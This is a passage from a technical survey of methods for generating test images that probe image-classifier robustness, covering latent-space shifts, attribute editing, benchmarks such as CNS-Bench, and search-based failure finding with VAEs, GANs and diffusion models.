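The truncation shift needs particular care because R changes the whole code. In the linear approximation, R multiplies every image's difference from the average image, so going from 0.9 to 1.1 increases that difference by 22%. The result should look more like added contrast than a new kind of scene. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) cites evidence that the images a diffusion model considers most probable tend to be over-smoothed, while less probable ones can have richer texture. A classifier trained at R = 0.9 may therefore have seen unusually smooth pictures. In the ImageNet version, Friedman and Chowers mostly left out the images at R = 1.1 because of strong artefacts, so image quality probably accounts for at least some of truncation's effect.

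Longer codes are also not a reliable way to get rare images. In *Boost-and-Skip*, Um, Kim and Ye (2025) tried to make diffusion models produce more rare examples. With fresh randomness at each step, starting from stronger noise had little effect by itself, because the later steps nearly erased the difference. It worked when they also skipped some of the earliest steps. Without fresh randomness, the same combination produced points that lay on neither circle in a test with points on two circles. This is only indirect evidence, because *Control+Shift* skips no steps, but it fits the artefacts at R = 1.1.

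### Calibrating the scale

A natural correction is to measure how much the generated image changes when each code moves slightly. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) does this for VAE decoders. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the code, a small step dz moves the image by a distance whose square is dzᵀ JᵀJ dz. Adding up these distances along a path gives the path's length in image space. *Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds* (2026) also uses this measure, because small steps in latent space can have very different effects on the image.

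For the kind of generator in *Control+Shift*, the correction achieves little. Karczewski and colleagues prove that if the code has as many numbers as the image and the map between them is one-to-one, the shortest path by this measure is always a plain cross-fade between the two pictures, so the corrected distance is just pixel distance. They propose another measure, based on how much noise a diffusion model must add and remove to turn one image into the other. On pairs of ImageNet photographs, it had a correlation of 53% with SSIM, a formula that compares local structure, but about −7% with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to approximate human judgements of similarity. Different measures of visible change can therefore rank the same test sets differently. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) rejects pixel distance and also ordinary classifier features, which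 tiny adversarial patterns can distort. It takes its distances from a network trained to resist such patterns.

A tester can still calibrate a scale with existing tools. Perceptual path length, which Karras and colleagues used to compare Z with W, is the average perceptual change per small step between two codes. *Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality* (2025) calculates it by cutting the path into equal intervals and adding up the changes. A tester could use the running total to set the levels of a test, choosing angles at which the total has risen by equal amounts instead of equally spaced angles. *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) takes another approach and trains the generator to have more even steps.

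Human ratings are a more direct check. *DistortBench* (2026) tests models on hand-designed distortions such as blur, at five levels of severity. For 10,125 distorted images, average human quality scores fell from 4.08 at the first level to 3.52, 3.06, 2.50 and 2.01, so raters saw nearly equal steps. But for 3 of the 25 types of distortion, the scores did not fall consistently from level to level. A latent scale would need the same check for each shift. *CNS-Bench* (2025) makes this easier by varying the strength of one named change at a time.

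Steps that look equal to people may not be equal for a classifier. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes that the same nominal level of degradation may affect different models differently. The shape of an accuracy curve also depends on the units used to measure the shift. In *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025), a shift of 0.02 on one common statistical scale meant a 12% difference in the data, and a shift six times as large on that scale only doubled the difference. Because a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another, any claim that accuracy falls "linearly" needs to specify the scale.

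### Choosing the training data

*Control+Shift* requires the tester to train the classifier, because the shift is defined only relative to a known training region. The tester can use it to compare architectures and training methods, but not to measure the robustness of a classifier already trained on photographs.

Training on generated images may also change how much accuracy falls under a shift. In *Fast and Useful* (2026), classifiers for 100 ImageNet classes reached 77.1% accuracy when trained on real photographs, and between 17.1% and 45.1% when trained only on generated images, depending on how the images were made. Yet on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions, the best classifier trained on generated images scored 30.3%, almost the same as the 30.8% scored by the classifier trained on photographs. Accuracy fell much further for the classifier trained on photographs,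 so the fall measured after one kind of training is a poor estimate of the fall after the other.

*ControlledShifts* (2026) also chooses the training region, but without a generator. It divides about 45,000 recorded driving scenes by a measured characteristic, then trains models that predict traffic movement on one part and keeps the other for testing. It also includes a random division with no shift as a baseline. Every scene is real, but the tester can only use conditions that someone has recorded, and models may do worse on the held-out scenes simply because those scenes are harder. Friedman and Chowers could rule out that explanation for the overlap shift by training a network on the whole latent space. The same control would work here, by training a model on scenes from both parts and checking whether it also does worse on the held-out kind.

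## How is one named property, such as snow or glasses, changed?

Rotating a latent region by 45 degrees shifts the test images by a known angle in latent space, but nobody can name what has changed in them. The same is true of a latent direction picked at random, because training rewards a generator for plausible images and doesn't tie any direction to a word such as "snow". A random direction in StyleSpace changes all 9,088 style parameters a little, and can change hair, lighting, pose and background together.

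A tester often needs to know which property a latent perturbation changed. Suppose a classifier decides whether a person is wearing glasses, and a perturbation flips its answer. The new answer is correct if the perturbation removed the glasses, but wrong if it only thickened the eyebrows. A developer who wants to repair the classifier also needs to know which property changed in order to decide what kind of photographs to collect.

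The tester can start from a word and look for a change that matches it, or find a change that affects the model under test and then name it.

### From a word to a direction

Early methods learned a direction in latent space from labelled examples. According to Wu and colleagues, one such method needed about 10,000 faces with the attribute and 10,000 without it. Their own method needs only 10 to 30 faces with the attribute. For each style parameter, they measure how many standard deviations each example lies from the average of all generated faces. They then divide the size of the mean difference by the spread of the differences across the examples. A high ratio means that the parameter is unusual in the same way in nearly every example, so it probably controls the attribute. They tested the method on sideburns, smiles and grey hair. When they used 20 examples and searched only parameters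 that act on the relevant part of the face, the top five parameters included, more than 92% of the time, one that was confirmed to control the attribute.

*StyleCLIP* (2021) removed the need for the examples. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that convert pictures and texts into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a matching caption get similar lists. One of its three methods converts a text prompt into a direction in StyleSpace that works for any image. This method requires preparation only once per generator, whereas another takes several minutes of optimisation for every image and prompt.

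*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) turned these directions into a test. The tester types a list of attributes. For each one, the program subtracts CLIP's numbers for a neutral phrase, such as "a face", from its numbers for the same phrase with the attribute added. It then finds the style parameters that shift an image's CLIP numbers in the same direction. An optimiser adjusts the strength of the edit to push the classifier towards the opposite answer. Penalties limit changes to the picture's overall structure and to the attribute the classifier is supposed to detect. The classifier's sensitivity to an attribute is the average change in its predicted probability when that attribute is edited.

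Bushy eyebrows had the largest effect on an eyeglasses classifier. Shorter hair or a less joyful expression made an age classifier more likely to label a face as old. To check the method against a known answer, the experimenters trained an age classifier on faces in which nearly all the young people had a fringe and almost no one else did. The method correctly identified the fringe as the most influential attribute. In a user study, participants judged that the edited picture still had its original label in 88% to 94% of responses.

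The method can only find weaknesses the tester thought to list. It also uses CLIP both to find the directions and to check that the edits changed the intended attribute, so a bias in CLIP could affect both steps without anyone noticing.

### From a change to a name

Detect, Chen and colleagues' test generator, works in the opposite order. It first looks for single style parameters that influence the classifier, then uses a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about pictures, to identify what changed.

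Its definitions compare pairs of images, x and x', that differ in only one feature. The feature is relevant to the task if at least one such pair has two different correct labels. It is irrelevant if every such pair has the same correct label. An irrelevant feature is spurious if, for at least one pair,

|F_t(x') − F_t(x)| > τ,

where F_t is the classifier's logit for the target class (its raw score before conversion to a probability) and τ is a threshold. For a glasses classifier, the presence of glasses is relevant and eyebrow thickness is irrelevant. If thicker eyebrows move the logit by more than τ, eyebrow thickness is spurious and Detect reports a fault. When a relevant feature changes, the output ought to change too, so a fault there means that the classifier's new answer disagrees with the new correct label.

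No finite test can establish that a feature is irrelevant in this sense, because the definition covers every possible pair, so Detect uses a majority vote over several images. The definitions also require that nothing else changes, which no StyleGAN space guarantees. StyleSpace has a disentanglement score of 0.75, against 0.54 for W, but its score depends on the test images, and Wu and colleagues measured 0.63 for StyleSpace in a separate comparison with W+. If an edit clearly changes a relevant feature and slightly changes something else, Detect still counts the edit as relevant.

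Detect starts with a randomly generated image. It estimates how strongly each style parameter affects the target logit from the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes with the parameter. The preferred version, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over ten noisy copies of the style parameters and takes about 6 seconds. Testing all 9,088 parameters one by one took 140 seconds and found less influential parameters. Detect keeps the 15 most sensitive parameters in each coarse or middle layer and the 5 most sensitive in each fine layer.

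It then changes each of these parameters separately, by a fixed step of 10 in the direction that should lower the classifier's confidence. If the logit falls by more than 40%, the vision-language model receives the original image, the changed image and a mask marking where they differ. For the glasses task, the model checks only whether glasses have appeared or disappeared. If it answers yes, a further search looks for the smallest change that flips the classifier's prediction, and the vision-language model gives the resulting image a new label.

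Chen and colleagues compared two glasses classifiers with almost the same accuracy. ResNet50, a convolutional network with all its layers trained on the CelebA collection of celebrity faces, reached 99.70%. SWAG, a vision transformer with only its last two layers trained on CelebA, reached 99.17%. Among the parameters that influenced more than one image, 65% were relevant for the ResNet50, compared with 41% for SWAG. The ResNet50's spurious features included frame style, eyebrow height and clothing. SWAG's were more often properties of the whole picture, such as exposure and face width.

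The difference is probably real, but the percentages are less reliable than they look. The published table has 94 parameters for the ResNet50, with 68 counted as relevant and 36 as spurious, and 60 for SWAG, with 39 counted as relevant and 56 as spurious. Some parameters must therefore be in both groups, perhaps because the same parameter added glasses to one face and altered only the eyebrows on another. Counting images instead avoids this problem and widens the gap: 79% of the influential changes are relevant for the ResNet50 and 33% for SWAG. However, restricting the analysis to repeatedly used parameters left out about two thirds of SWAG's influential images but only a quarter of the ResNet50's.

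Heat maps, a common way to see which pixels a classifier depends on, were less informative here. They repeatedly highlighted the area around the eyes, so they couldn't show whether a classifier depended on the glasses or on the eyebrows just above them.

Chen and colleagues also compared Detect, which changes one parameter at a time, with Mimicry, which blends W codes from different classes until the classifier is close to changing its answer. On the glasses task, Detect took 1.3 seconds per test and Mimicry took 97. Detect's images also kept more of the original structure, scoring 0.73 to Mimicry's 0.42 on a similarity measure where identical images score 1. For a car detector, however, Mimicry's images came closer to the point where the answer changes. For gender, which depends on much of the face, Detect did worse than Mimicry when limited to relevant parameters and better when it could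 use any sensitive parameter.

Chen and colleagues retrained the last layer of the ResNet50 on a mix of 80% original photographs and 20% generated images to see whether the findings could help repair a classifier. Accuracy on generated images held out from training rose from 93.5% to 100%, while accuracy on CelebA stayed at 99.7%. The held-out images came from the same generator and search as the generated training images, and the same vision-language model labelled them, so this result doesn't establish that the classifier improved on difficult photographs.

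### A slider for snow

StyleGAN works best when trained on one kind of picture, such as faces or cars. Testing classifiers of everyday objects under snow or fog requires a generator that covers many more kinds of picture. *CNS-Bench* (Olaf Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) uses the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 2.0 for this.

Adding "in heavy snow" to the prompt only switches snow on or off, and it often rearranges the whole scene, so the picture with snow is no longer a variation of the picture without it. Dünkel and colleagues also tried moving gradually from the numerical representation of one prompt to that of the other, but for some classes the images stopped looking realistic, and the shift did not always grow steadily.

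They settled on a technique from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*. It trains a small correction to the generator's weights, called a LoRA adapter. If a layer has a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, the correction is the product of a d × r matrix and an r × k matrix, with r much smaller than d or k. The correction can therefore change the layer in only a few independent ways. The generator's own weights θ stay fixed during training, and the finished slider is

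θ* = θ + s·θ_LoRA,

where s is the strength chosen by the tester. At s = 0 the generator is unchanged, and larger values should give more snow.

A diffusion model works by predicting the noise in an unfinished picture, so the training target is also a noise prediction. In its general form, with ε for the predicted noise, the target is

ε(c) + η[ε(c₊) − ε(c₋)].

Here c is the prompt for the object, c₊ describes more of the property, and c₋ describes less of it. The adapter learns to make the generator respond to c alone as though it were also being pushed from c₋ towards c₊, and η sets the size of that push. *CNS-Bench* uses a simpler version with two prompts, one naming the class and the other naming the class "in" the shift.

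The adapter acts only in the last 75% of the noise-removal steps. Diffusion models determine the layout of a picture first, so an adapter that was active from the start could move or reshape the object, and a classifier might then fail because of the new pose instead of the snow. Pictures made at different adapter strengths share the same early steps, so they tend to keep the same composition.

A slider changes the generator's weights and leaves the latent code alone. It replaces G_θ(z) with G_θ*(z), whereas a latent perturbation replaces it with G_θ(z'). The code is still a typical draw from the prior, but the generator is no longer the one that learned to turn such draws into plausible images. As s grows, there is less reason to trust that the images are realistic, so they need checking.

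### Removing images that have lost their class

*CNS-Bench* covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Eight are styles: cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo. The other six are snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. Snow looks different on a dog and on a volcano, so each combination of class and shift has its own adapter. Training all 1,400 adapters took about 2,000 GPU hours. For each combination, *CNS-Bench* uses 50 starting noises and generates images from each one without the shift and at five severities (s = 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5), for a total of 420,000 images.

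Some of these images no longer showed the intended object, so Dünkel and colleagues needed a filter. The usual filter uses CLIP to compare the image with a caption naming the class. Theirs combines four comparisons. Two use CLIP to compare the image with captions, one naming only the class and the other naming both the class and the shift. The other two compare the shifted image with its unshifted original, one using CLIP and the other using another network, DINOv2. The filter removes an image if at least two comparisons indicate that it no longer shows the class. None of these networks was trained on ImageNet, so the filter is less likely to make the same mistakes as the classifiers under test.

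To evaluate the filter, people labelled about 2,700 difficult images with snow or cartoon shifts, and the experimenters added the easy ones automatically. The new filter was right 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the CLIP filter. Both caught a similar share of the images that had lost their class (88% for the new filter and 90% for CLIP), but the new filter wrongly removed only 12% of the images that had kept their class, while CLIP removed 36%. Wrongly removed images tend to be hard ones, so removing them can make a classifier's accuracy drop look too small. A ResNet-50 appeared to lose less accuracy with the CLIP filter than it did on the images that people had approved, and more with no filter.

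The final benchmark has 192,168 images, or 32,028 at each of the six settings. The counts are equal because the benchmark keeps a starting noise only if its images are valid at every setting. Every setting therefore tests the same scenes, but only those in which the object survived the strongest edit. People checked 300 of the benchmark's images and rejected 3.

The slider value s is also only a rough guide to how visible the shift is. Raising s by 0.5 improved the image's match to the shift, as measured by CLIP, in 73% of cases. People found the shift clearly visible in 24% of images at s = 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. A classifier that does well at s = 1 has therefore been tested mostly on images in which the shift is not clearly visible.

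### Failure points and changing rankings

A graded shift makes it possible to record when a classifier first fails. For an image X(S) of class c at strength S, the failure point is

s = min{S : f(X(S)) ≠ c},

the smallest strength at which the classifier f gives a wrong answer. In practice it is the first of the tested strengths at which this happens. The formula doesn't require the classifier to keep failing at higher strengths.

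Collecting the failure points of many images shows whether a classifier deteriorates gradually or suddenly. With snow, the number of failures rose gradually, but with the cartoon style, many failures occurred at 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that some classifiers may have switched to "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. If so, some of these failures result more from the list of permitted answers than from an inability to recognise a drawn animal.

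*CNS-Bench* tested more than 40 classifiers. The table gives its accuracy figures for five designs of similar size, averaged over all 14 shifts. The last column gives the relative corruption error (lower is better), which is the increase in a classifier's errors under the shifts divided by the increase for AlexNet, a network from 2012.

| Classifier | No shift | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 2.5 | Relative error |
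|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba | 91% | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 0.574 |
| DeiT3 (transformer) | 91% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 79% | 0.610 |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% | 0.686 |
| ResNet-152 (convolutional) | 89% | 88% | 85% | 80% | 73% | 0.790 |
| ViT (transformer) | 87% | 86% | 82% | 77% | 69% | 0.926 |

ConvNeXt is two points ahead of VMamba without a shift and one point behind at the strongest setting, so the better choice of classifier could depend on how severe the expected conditions are. Averaging over 14 shifts also hides larger reversals. With the painting style, ViT lost less accuracy than the other designs at low strength and more at high strength. With the cartoon style, the order of the designs was the same at every strength.

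The ranking also depends on how robustness is defined. Classifiers that are more accurate on unshifted images tend to be more accurate on shifted ones too. When Dünkel and colleagues subtracted this effect, ConvNeXt ranked above DeiT3, although DeiT3 ranked higher by relative error. The same correction removed the apparent advantage of larger models. Relative error also varied with training method. For one transformer design trained on the same ImageNet images, it was 0.926 with ordinary training on labels and 0.636 when training began with DINO, which learns from images without labels.

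### Properties that change together

Edits tend to reproduce combinations of properties found in the training images. For example, making hair grey also added wrinkles. If a vision system fails after a "snow" edit, the snow may therefore not be the cause. In the faces that Wu and colleagues studied, big lips were correlated with skin colour, high cheekbones with smiling, and bags under the eyes with eye size. They couldn't separate earrings from gender, and they list gender, wrinkles and beards as attributes related to their controls for glasses.

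This casts some doubt on the most striking result about glasses. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* and Detect both found that eyebrows influence a glasses classifier, but the two results are not fully independent, because both papers tested a ResNet50 trained on CelebA and used a StyleGAN2 generator first trained on the same collection of faces. Chen and colleagues mention that adding or removing glasses can slightly change the eyebrows. If an eyebrow edit also slightly changes the glasses, for instance by fading the upper rim, an effect of the glasses would appear in both tests as an effect of the eyebrows.

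*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* provides some evidence that such mixing matters. It repeats the test of the deliberately biased age classifier with AttGAN, a generator trained on labelled attributes to keep them apart. The fringe still had a strong effect, but the other attributes had less than before. According to the paper, this is probably because AttGAN separates the attributes better, which would mean that StyleGAN had exaggerated some of the sensitivities. However, AttGAN needs new labels and new training for every new attribute.

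Diffusion models have the same difficulty. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), edits that made faces more male removed make-up but kept long hair, since CelebA includes men with long hair. When the target was a woman with a beard, a rare combination in CelebA, the model tended to leave the face unchanged. This could also mislead a tester, because if the picture hardly changes, the classifier's answer won't change either and the test will count as a pass.

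One precaution is to measure an edit's side effects on other attributes. Wu and colleagues move the target attribute by a set amount, as measured by a classifier for it, and average the resulting changes in the other attributes' classifier scores. But these classifiers have learned the same combinations of attributes, so the lipstick classifier, for example, could miss strong lipstick on a man. Wu and colleagues therefore use the change in each score, which follows the visible change better than the classifier's yes-or-no answer does. They also measure how much the scores vary between nearly identical images, to avoid mistaking noise for a side effect.

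People can check the edits instead. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) used annotators to judge whether an edit had changed a person's apparent sex correctly and left blond hair, grey hair and smiling unchanged. It used these three attributes partly because others, such as a big nose, are too subjective. This kind of check can detect side effects only in the attributes annotators are asked about.

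Another approach is to prevent the mixing during training. Gandikota and colleagues found that a single pair of prompts sometimes gave a direction that also changed unwanted attributes. To stop an age slider from changing race, they name the same race in both the "older" and "younger" prompts, repeat this for different races, and add up the differences, so that race tends to cancel out. *CNS-Bench* has no such term in its training target. Its adapters are meant to learn whatever accompanies a shift in a given class, which may make the pictures more lifelike but makes failures harder to explain. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that the named shift is not always the only cause of a failure.

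Some image datasets come with records that name the property to be changed. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained a type of VAE on medical scans together with the scanner type and the patient's recorded sex. To change the scanner, they encode a scan, replace the scanner type and decode with the same latent code, which should preserve the patient's anatomy. The scanner label is reliable because it comes from hospital records. But limiting the change to the scanner's effect depends on their assumption that scanner type and sex influence the image separately, with no further links between them. If one scanner's patients were older on average, the model might learn signs of age as part of that scanner's style.

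More recent work uses general image editors, which take instructions in plain words. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written requirement, for example that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The tester lists features that should make no difference, such as the type and colour of that vehicle. An editor changes one feature at a time, with instructions to preserve the rest. For each edited image that caused a failure, a vision-language model describes every difference it detects from the original. *SeFaR* then groups similar descriptions.

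When the instruction was to change the vehicle's colour, blue, green and teal were common factors in the failures, although teal was not on the original list. This alone is weak evidence that teal causes failures, because the editor may simply produce a lot of teal cars. Mozumder and colleagues therefore run another round, in which they ask the editor to make only one of the discovered changes to the original images. If a colour keeps producing failures in this round, it is more likely to be the cause, though the editor may still be changing something else when it makes a car teal.

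## How are failing inputs found, and which kind of generator gives usable ones?

*SeFaR* and *CNS-Bench* need a tester to list the changes to try, but a search does not. It starts from one latent code, tries small changes to it, and scores how close the model under test is to making an error. It then continues from the changes that bring the model closer to one.

### Following the error back to the code

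A tester with full access to the model under test can calculate a promising direction instead of guessing one. Let L be the classifier's loss, which rises as its confidence in the correct label falls. Training uses the derivatives of L to adjust the classifier's weights. A gradient search leaves the weights alone and carries the derivatives back through the image x and the generator to the code z:

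∂L/∂z = Jᵀ ∂L/∂x,

where J is again the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the code. The result has one value for each number in the code, and its sign shows whether raising or lowering that number makes an error more likely.

Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025) tested traffic-sign classifiers this way in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*. Their generator was a conditional VAE, whose decoder receives a class label along with the code. They trained it on about 39,000 photographs of German signs in 43 classes. The code had 16 numbers, which were meant to capture properties common to all signs, such as brightness and size.

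For each test, the program chose a class and drew a code z with every number between −1 and 1. It then built up a displacement d, starting from zero, by repeating this step 20 times:

d ← clip(d + 0.05·sign(∂L/∂z), −0.5, 0.5).

Each number in the code moved by 0.05 in the direction that increased the loss, but stayed within 0.5 of its starting value. The decoder turned z + d into the test image, and the chosen class served as the correct label.

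The program made 2,000 tests for each class, or 86,000 in all, in about seven minutes. The classifier failed on 76% of them, compared with about 8% of images generated from random codes. A second classifier, with 98.9% accuracy, failed on 44% of tests and 1.7% of images from random codes. Failure rates also varied a lot between signs. The first classifier failed on nearly every "bicycles crossing" sign but on only 2.6% of "no entry" signs.

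Signs with few training photographs tended to have more failures. The classifier may have learned these signs poorly, but the VAE was trained on the same few photographs, so it may also have generated poor images of them. Speth and colleagues report no human check of the images, so it is unclear how many of the failures are genuine.

They also clustered the codes of the images on which the classifier did badly, since failures with similar codes should share a visible property. To check this, they planted a fault by mislabeling training photographs with bright borders, which made up 10% of the training set. They then tested the "no passing" sign and compared the clusters with the average code of bright-bordered images, measuring distance as the largest difference in any of the code's 16 numbers. One cluster of 385 tests was 0.41 away, and its central code decoded to a sign with bright surroundings.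 For the classifier without the fault, no cluster was closer than 1.09.

The clustering can therefore recover a known fault. In ordinary use the fault isn't known in advance, so a person has to look at the images in a cluster and work out what they share. The method also can't find a fault that depends on a property the VAE doesn't represent. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the VAE's images were too blurred for Speth and colleagues to test a classifier.

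### Breeding codes

The search that Maryam and colleagues used is a genetic one, which needs only the classifier's outputs. Its score is the margin between the expected class and its strongest rival:

margin(x) = p_expected(x) − max p_i(x), over all other classes i,

where p is the classifier's confidence. If a digit classifier gives a picture of a 5 a confidence of 0.90 for "5" and 0.06 for "3", the margin is 0.84. A negative margin means that the classifier has made an error.

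The search begins with 25 mutated copies of the seed's code. A mutation replaces a code z with z + ε·δ, where ε is a list of standard normal random numbers and δ is the step size. In each round, the generator turns all 25 codes into images and the classifier scores them. The 10 codes with the smallest margins survive. To produce each of the 15 replacements, the program picks two survivors, cuts both codes at the same random point, joins the start of one to the end of the other, and mutates the result. If the smallest margin hasn't improved since the previous round, δ doubles. Once the margin improves, δ returns to its starting value.

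After each mutation, the program clamps every number in the code to the range seen in the generator's ordinary codes. Preliminary experiments suggested that images were often invalid without this. But clamping doesn't preserve the prior, because repeated mutations still tend to increase the code's norm, even when every number stays in range.

### Blending two classes

Style mixing starts from two codes and looks for a blend that confuses the classifier. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) used it in Mimicry, which they introduced in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*. Mimicry first asks a StyleGAN for an image of a chosen class, say a 5, and checks that the classifier reads it correctly. It then finds the classifier's second choice, perhaps 6, and generates a code for that class. It blends the two W codes, w₀ and w₁:

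w' = κ·w₀ + (1 − κ)·w₁,

with a separate weight κ for each layer of the generator. Since the coarse layers mainly control shape and the finer ones texture and colour, an image can take most of its shape from the 5 and most of its texture from the 6.

An evolutionary optimiser adjusts the weights to minimise

|p₀ − p₁| / (p₀ + p₁),

where p₀ and p₁ are the classifier's confidences in the two classes. With confidences of 0.90 and 0.05, the value is 0.89. With 0.48 and 0.46, it is only 0.02. A second objective rewards combinations of weights that differ from earlier ones. If a third class becomes the closest rival during the search, Mimicry can switch to it. In the experiments, each search could use up to 15,000 predictions. Since Mimicry aims for a tie, the image it returns may be on either side of the boundary and is not always a failure.

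Merabishvili and colleagues look for the smallest blend that changes the prediction, using a single weight for the layers they mix. They find it by binary search. If the halfway blend changes the prediction, they try a smaller one, and otherwise a larger one. Ten such steps narrow the weight down to about a thousandth of its range, though the method can miss the smallest blend if the prediction changes back and forth along the way. (They also test a search that only lowers the truncation setting ψ.)

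Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, replace the search with a single step. They encode a seed image and move its code a chosen distance towards the code of an image from another class. Their autoencoder uses a fixed list of codes, so they round the result to the nearest entries before decoding it. Repeating this with many images from other classes explores many directions around the seed, with one generated image per direction.

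### Three generators under one search

Most comparisons change both the generator and the search. Maryam and colleagues used the same genetic search with a VAE, a GAN and Stable Diffusion 1.5. They tested five tasks: MNIST's handwritten digits, SVHN's house numbers, the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza. Each generator supplied 100 starting images per task. They ran the search once with an initial step of 1/10,000 of the range of the latent values and once with a step ten times as large.

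Then 364 paid participants said what the misclassified images showed. Two of them saw each image, and each chose a class or said that it showed none. An image counted as valid only if both chose a class. The percentages are out of all failures, so any image on which the two disagreed counts against its generator.

On CIFAR-10 with large steps, the classifier correctly identified 87 of the 100 starting images from Stable Diffusion. The search found a failure from each of the 87, in 14 rounds on average. People judged 54 of these failures valid, and 37 of those were usable, meaning that they also still showed the original class. The GAN started with 69 correctly identified images and produced a failure from each, but only 22 were valid and 5 usable. Of the VAE's 39 failures, 12 were valid and 4 usable. All three generators had a 100% success rate by the usual measure, which is the share of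 correctly identified starting images that led to a failure.

The table shows how many failures were usable in every task.

| Task | Step | VAE | GAN | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | small | 2 of 4 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 44 |
| | large | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | small | 7 of 33 | 5 of 36 | 15 of 66 |
| | large | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
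| CIFAR-10 | small | 5 of 32 | 4 of 46 | 29 of 78 |
| | large | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | small | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 39 of 86 |
| | large | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | small | 21 of 25 | 36 of 87 | 65 of 71 |
| | large | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Stable Diffusion gave the most usable tests on photographs of objects, with either step size. But with large steps on MNIST, the GAN gave 42 usable tests, the VAE 36 and Stable Diffusion 12. Stable Diffusion may have done worse there because it was first trained on colour pictures and then adapted to small grey digits.

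The VAE's high percentages on ImageNet are misleading. Its starting images were reconstructions of real test photographs, and the search used only those the classifier recognised, which were 14 of 100 teddy bears and 25 of 100 pizzas.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence across the generators that larger steps make images less valid or less likely to keep their label. Stable Diffusion on house numbers was an exception. Larger steps raised the number of failures from 66 to 95 but reduced the usable ones from 15 to 4, so counting failures alone would have favored the worse setting.

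The comparison also can't separate the kind of generator from its size and training. Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures before Maryam and colleagues adapted it to each task. The CIFAR-10 GAN was a much smaller network trained only on the classifier's training images. For ImageNet they used BigGAN, a larger GAN, and the results were much better. The GAN and Stable Diffusion also received a class label or prompt throughout the search, while the VAE did not.

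Stable Diffusion's guidance scale may have put it at a disadvantage. This setting controls how closely an image follows the prompt, and the paper reports 3.5 for the starting images and 1.4 during the search. If those values are correct, the prompt had less influence on the class during the search, and some images may have lost their class for that reason alone. However, the stated aim was to preserve the label more strongly during the search, so the paper may have the two values reversed.

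### What a usable test costs

On CIFAR-10, the GAN took 1.7 milliseconds to generate an image, the VAE 2.5 and Stable Diffusion 1,903. At 25 images a round, a failure with large steps required about 11 minutes of generation with Stable Diffusion and about one second with the GAN. Dividing the total by the number of usable tests gives about 26 minutes for each Stable Diffusion test and about 15 seconds for each GAN test. (These estimates assume that the generator makes one image at a time.)

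To find one usable test, a person would have to check about 14 of the GAN's failures but only 2 or 3 of Stable Diffusion's. Stable Diffusion is therefore the better choice overall if avoiding one image check justifies slightly over two minutes of extra computing. On MNIST there is no such trade-off, because the GAN was faster and produced more usable tests.

Training time depends on whether a pretrained model is available. The ImageNet GAN took 15 days to train and the VAE about 42 hours. Adapting Stable Diffusion, which was already pretrained, to the two ImageNet classes took half an hour.

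Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues turned this experiment into a browser-based tool in *GIFTbench* (2026). The user picks one of the four datasets and a generator, then uploads a classifier or selects a default one. The tool shows the original and altered images side by side, with the predictions and the number of rounds. In a small demonstration with ten pizza seeds, the GAN produced nine failures. Four of the examples shown were pizzas seen from above that the classifier labelled "trifle", a layered dessert. Such a pattern could help a developer choose new training photographs, but Maryam and colleagues warn that only validated images can be relied on to judge or retrain a classifier.

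The tool does not support object detection, and it covers only two of ImageNet's thousand classes, teddy bears and pizzas. Results for those two differed greatly, so they are a weak basis for predicting the other 998. The default classifiers are also old, and the ImageNet one is a VGG19 network, a 2014 design, with 75% accuracy. A search might have to alter images more to make a stronger classifier fail.

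### A gradient search through a diffusion model

In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) tested three newer classifiers, WideResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-M and the large vision transformer ViT-L-16. Their method, HyNeA, runs a gradient search through a diffusion model but keeps the starting noise fixed. It copies parts of the diffusion model into an additional network, whose output adjusts the diffusion model's layers. This output is zero at first, so the image starts out unchanged. The search trains the additional network separately for each test. The training loss combines the pixel distance from the original image with a term that pushes the classifier towards a chosen wrong class.

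Across ten ImageNet classes, HyNeA always produced the intended error. For WideResNet-50, it needed about 25 classifier evaluations and 94 seconds per test, compared with about 700 evaluations and 206 seconds for GIFTbench and about 2,500 evaluations and 109 seconds for Mimicry. HyNeA's advantage is much smaller in time than in evaluations because it has to backpropagate through every denoising step. It also requires access to the classifier's internals, which the other two do not.

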